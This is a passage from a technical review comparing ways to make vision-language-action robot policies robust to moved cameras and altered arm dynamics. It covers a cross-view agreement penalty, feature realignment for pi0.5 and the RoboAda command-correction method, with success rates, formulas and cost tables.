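If the correct value is 0 and the policy predicts 1 from one view and −1 from the other, the ordinary part of the loss is 1, the same as if it predicted 1 from both. With λ = 0.1, the penalty raises the total loss to 1.4 when the predictions disagree, but leaves it at 1 when they share the same error. In the code, the total loss for disagreement is about 2.8 times that for a shared error, because the ordinary loss averages over 32 numbers, most of them padding, while the penalty averages over only the seven real ones.

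The penalty raises success with a moved camera from 79.8% to 87.2% and leaves success with the original camera about the same, at 94.2%. Huang and colleagues trained each version three times, and the worst run with the penalty (86.9%) beat the best one without it (80.7%). This is good evidence that the penalty helps, though most of the improvement over fixed-camera training comes from the varied views.

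They also tried pairing predictions from unrelated moments. Success fell to 25.8% with a moved camera and 50.8% with the original one. They conclude that the method depends on correct pairs and does not just smooth the policy's output in general. The drop shows that wrong pairs are harmful, but penalising a policy for giving different commands in different situations would harm almost any policy. Penalising differences between predictions from two noisy copies of the same image would be a better test of the smoothing explanation.

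In another experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld part of the range of camera positions from training. The penalty still helped when the camera swung further around the table, moved further away or turned further than in training. It made the policy worse when the camera was 15 degrees higher than usual, compared with only 8 degrees in the training pairs. It also lowered success with the original camera in this experiment.

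In the real-robot trials, three cameras recorded every demonstration simultaneously. Afterwards, the policy received a single camera image, either from one of those three positions or from one of three new ones. The table gives successes out of 30 for each task at the new positions.

| Task | Varied views only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Put a battery in a box | 17 | 23 |
| Take headphones off a stand | 5 | 14 |
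| Close a laptop | 26 | 30 |

The two policies did about equally well from the familiar camera positions, with 80 and 79 successes out of 90. From the new positions, the penalty helped in all nine combinations of task and position, so the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain was largest at the highest camera position, where successes rose from 11 to 20 out of 30. In simulation, however, a higher camera was the only case where the penalty made results worse, and the reason for this difference is unclear.

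### Realigning the visual features

Li and colleagues adapt a policy after its camera has moved. They divide a VLA into a vision encoder, which represents where things are, and the remaining layers, which turn that information into movement. They think a moved camera mainly disturbs the encoder's output, and the remaining layers still work.

To test this, they froze π0.5 and adjusted only the features F that the encoder produces for each patch of the image:

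F′ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

Here γ and β each contain 2,048 numbers, the same for every patch, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. Training these 4,096 values on one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint raised success from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger adjustment inside the encoder, with 4.7 million values, reached 90.8%. Fine-tuning 467 million values throughout the policy did no better, at 90.3%.

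The frozen layers can therefore still produce suitable movements if they receive suitable features. This doesn't show where the fault is, because a change early in a network can compensate for a problem later on. A fairer test would be to freeze the encoder and train a similar number of parameters in the action expert.

The closest comparison in Li and colleagues' paper adds trainable vectors to the policy's inputs without changing the image features. It averages 75.1% over changes in camera, light, texture and noise. They call this a modest improvement, but they report 83.6% for π0.5 without any adaptation.

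The adjustment also probably does not realign anything geometrically, because γ and β are the same for every patch and so cannot move information about a bowl from one part of the image to another. They could instead act as a constant signal for the new camera position, which later layers can use because π0.5 saw many viewpoints in pre-training. They could also weaken the moved camera's features so that the policy relies more on the wrist camera, which Li and colleagues left on. Repeating the experiment without the wrist image would show how much of the gain depends on it.

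A policy with stable visual features can still fail when the camera moves. In an exploratory experiment, Huang and colleagues gave π0.5 an additional set of features designed to stay the same across views. It succeeded in 15.3% of runs with a moved camera, no better than after ordinary training. The researchers suspect the policy kept using its normal image features instead. w²VLA also usually failed with a moved camera, even though it had a correct map of the target's location in the image.

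The adaptation adds little for changes other than the camera, because π0.5 already scores between 93.5% and 96.2% under changed light, texture and noise. The larger adjustment raises those scores by at most 1.1 points. Li and colleagues also adapted π0.5 to a new viewpoint on a real Franka arm and report consistent success on five tasks, but give no counts.

### Correcting the commands

Zhang and colleagues' RoboAda keeps the whole policy frozen, on the assumption that the planned movement is still right and only the arm's response has changed.

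Suppose the policy commands a movement of 10 mm but a weak arm moves only 5 mm. RoboAda uses a small network, trained earlier on the normal robot, to infer from the robot's readings of its own motion which command would normally have produced that movement, in this case 5 mm. It then compares the inferred command with the 10 mm command it sent. After several such comparisons, its estimate of the gain (the ratio of the inferred command to the sent one) approaches 0.5, and it sends a command closer to 20 mm whenever the policy plans 10 mm.

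A few labels could also be misleading, so RoboAda keeps three hypotheses for each direction of movement. In the table, x is the command sent.

| Hypothesis | Expected label | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | x | Normal arm |
| Fixed scaling and offset | ax + b | Weak actuators, constant bias |
| Offset that depends on the situation | ax + b(state) | Load that appears after the grasp |

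RoboAda checks how well each hypothesis predicts new labels before using those labels to update a and b, and weights the hypothesis accordingly. This prevents more flexible hypotheses from getting the most weight just by fitting noise.

The weights also determine how bold the correction is. Consider only two hypotheses, that nothing has changed (with weight w) and that the gain is exactly 0.5 (with weight 1 − w). For a planned movement p, the command with the smallest expected squared error is

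p × [w + 0.5(1 − w)] / [w + 0.25(1 − w)]

For p = 10 mm, RoboAda would send 12 mm if both hypotheses had equal weight, about 17 mm if w fell to 0.1, and 20 mm if w fell to zero.

RoboAda includes the hypothesis that nothing has changed because a method that always assumes some change will mistake random errors for one and adjust the commands to match. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Cosmos Policy. Under random errors, the frozen policy succeeded in 58.9% of runs. Success fell to 50.9% when RoboAda used only the fixed scaling and offset, and to 31.2% when it used only the hypothesis that depends on the situation. With all three hypotheses, it rose to 62.8%. Under the eleven physical changes, each version scored about 76%.

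To detect delay, RoboAda compares commanded and actual motion at several time lags. If it finds a delay, it skips the outdated commands at the start of each chunk.

The table shows the average success of the five policies in %.

| Change | Frozen policy | With RoboAda |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven physical changes to the robot | 27.8 | 62.9 |
| Five faults in joint friction and gravity compensation | 36.3 | 65.1 |
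| Objects 100 times heavier | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| Constant command errors | 56.1 | 85.1 |
| Random command errors | 52.8 | 58.5 |
| A push | 33.9 | 41.5 |

Zhang and colleagues chose the eleven physical changes themselves, and six of them are simple scalings, offsets or delays, which suit RoboAda's hypotheses very well. The joint faults are a fairer test because another group designed them. RoboAda's gain on these faults is nearly as large, so the method also works on changes that don't match its formulas exactly.

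RoboAda also works on a two-armed robot in RoboTwin 2.0. Adding a constant or random offset of at most a few degrees to each joint's target reduced Fast-WAM's success rate to 24.9%, and RoboAda raised it to 78.8%.

The correction takes time because the estimated gain reaches its true value only after four to six chunks of 16 commands on Cosmos Policy, or about three to five seconds. The correction also cannot exceed the arm's limits. If the arm makes only half of each commanded movement and the policy already plans more than half of the largest possible command, no command is large enough to make up the difference.

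RoboAda never changes the gripper command, so it can't stop an object from slipping or tilting between the fingers. It also doesn't correct for a moved camera or a misunderstood instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested it only in simulation and name tests on a real robot as the next step. The method depends on joint readings for its labels, and real readings contain errors that the simulator may not reproduce.

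### Random errors and pushes

RoboAda and RobustVLA can be compared directly on π0, because Zhang and colleagues repeated the action tests of Guo and colleagues. Under constant errors, π0 succeeds in 83.0% of runs with RoboAda and 56.1% with RobustVLA. Training with RobustVLA makes a policy slightly more tolerant of errors, but the policy does not measure them, so a constant error keeps pushing the arm off course. Under random errors, π0 succeeds in 54.3% of runs with RoboAda and 51.5% with RobustVLA. RoboAda can correct little of a random error, because an error that changes at every step can't be predicted from the previous ones.

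RobustVLA and RoboAda both bring small gains against pushes, but these results do not establish which is better, because the baseline scores and the pushes differ. In Guo and colleagues' test, which repeats the push every 40 to 50 steps, RobustVLA scored 40.8% and the ordinary π0 37.1%, a gain of 3.7 points. In Zhang and colleagues' test, which uses a single push, RoboAda scored 34.8% and the ordinary π0 28.5%, a gain of 6.3 points.

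Zhang and colleagues did not try RoboAda on a policy trained with RobustVLA. The combination is worth testing because RobustVLA mainly helps with corrupted images, while RoboAda mainly helps with a changed arm.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Success when nothing has changed | Needed in advance | Needed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustVLA on π0 | 96.0% → 95.5% | Retraining with extra gradient steps | Nothing |
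| Agreement between views | 93.6% → 94.2% | Retraining on paired camera images | Nothing |
| Adjusted visual features | No figure for the original camera | Nothing | One demonstration per task, short training |
| RoboAda | Up to 4.0 points lower | 1,200 recorded runs on the normal robot | Nothing |

RobustVLA and the agreement penalty change only the policy's training, so they do not slow the robot down. BYOVLA, which edits the images while the robot works, takes about 50 times as long per attempt as RobustVLA. Zhang and colleagues measured RoboAda on two world action models, where it added 1 to 2% to the time per step.

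The data can be the more serious obstacle. Most existing robot recordings show each moment from only one outside camera, so they can't supply the pairs that the agreement penalty requires. A laboratory would have to record new demonstrations with synchronised cameras. Adjusting the visual features takes far less data, but someone has to notice that the camera has moved and demonstrate each task again. If the camera moves a second time, the adjustment may no longer work.

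RoboAda lowers success on an unchanged robot only slightly, which compares well with other methods that adapt during a run. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt seven of these methods to work with the same policies. The strongest, GrBAL, averaged 52.3% success on Cosmos Policy under physical changes, compared with 69.6% for RoboAda. When nothing had changed, GrBAL lowered success from 95.0% to 81.3%. The team rebuilt methods that were designed for other kinds of controller, so the original developers might get better results.

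### Which remedies show what has changed

Of these methods, only RoboAda produces a readable description of the change, in the form of an estimated gain and offset for each direction of movement. On Cosmos Policy, the estimated gain stayed at 1.0 when nothing had changed. A softer controller lowered the estimated gain, and a load produced an estimated downward offset that began when the robot grasped the object.

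The adjusted visual features offer nothing comparable. γ and β contain only 4,096 numbers, but none of them measures how far the camera has moved. RobustVLA and the agreement penalty spread their effects across the policy's weights. RobustVLA's training record could at least show which perturbations raised the loss most, but this would describe the policy's weaknesses in training, not what has happened to a particular robot.

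World action models predict the images and robot positions that will follow each chunk, so a gap between prediction and outcome can be another warning sign. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of Cosmos Policy, this gap separated changed from normal runs almost perfectly for weaker commands, steady forces and long delays (AUROC of at least 0.97), but less well for loads that act only after the grasp (0.78 to 0.83). The gap shows only that something has changed, while RoboAda's estimates also show how the arm's response has changed. Neither identifies the cause. An estimated gain of 0.5, for example, might come from worn actuators or a wrong controller setting, and a technician would have to inspect the arm to find out which.
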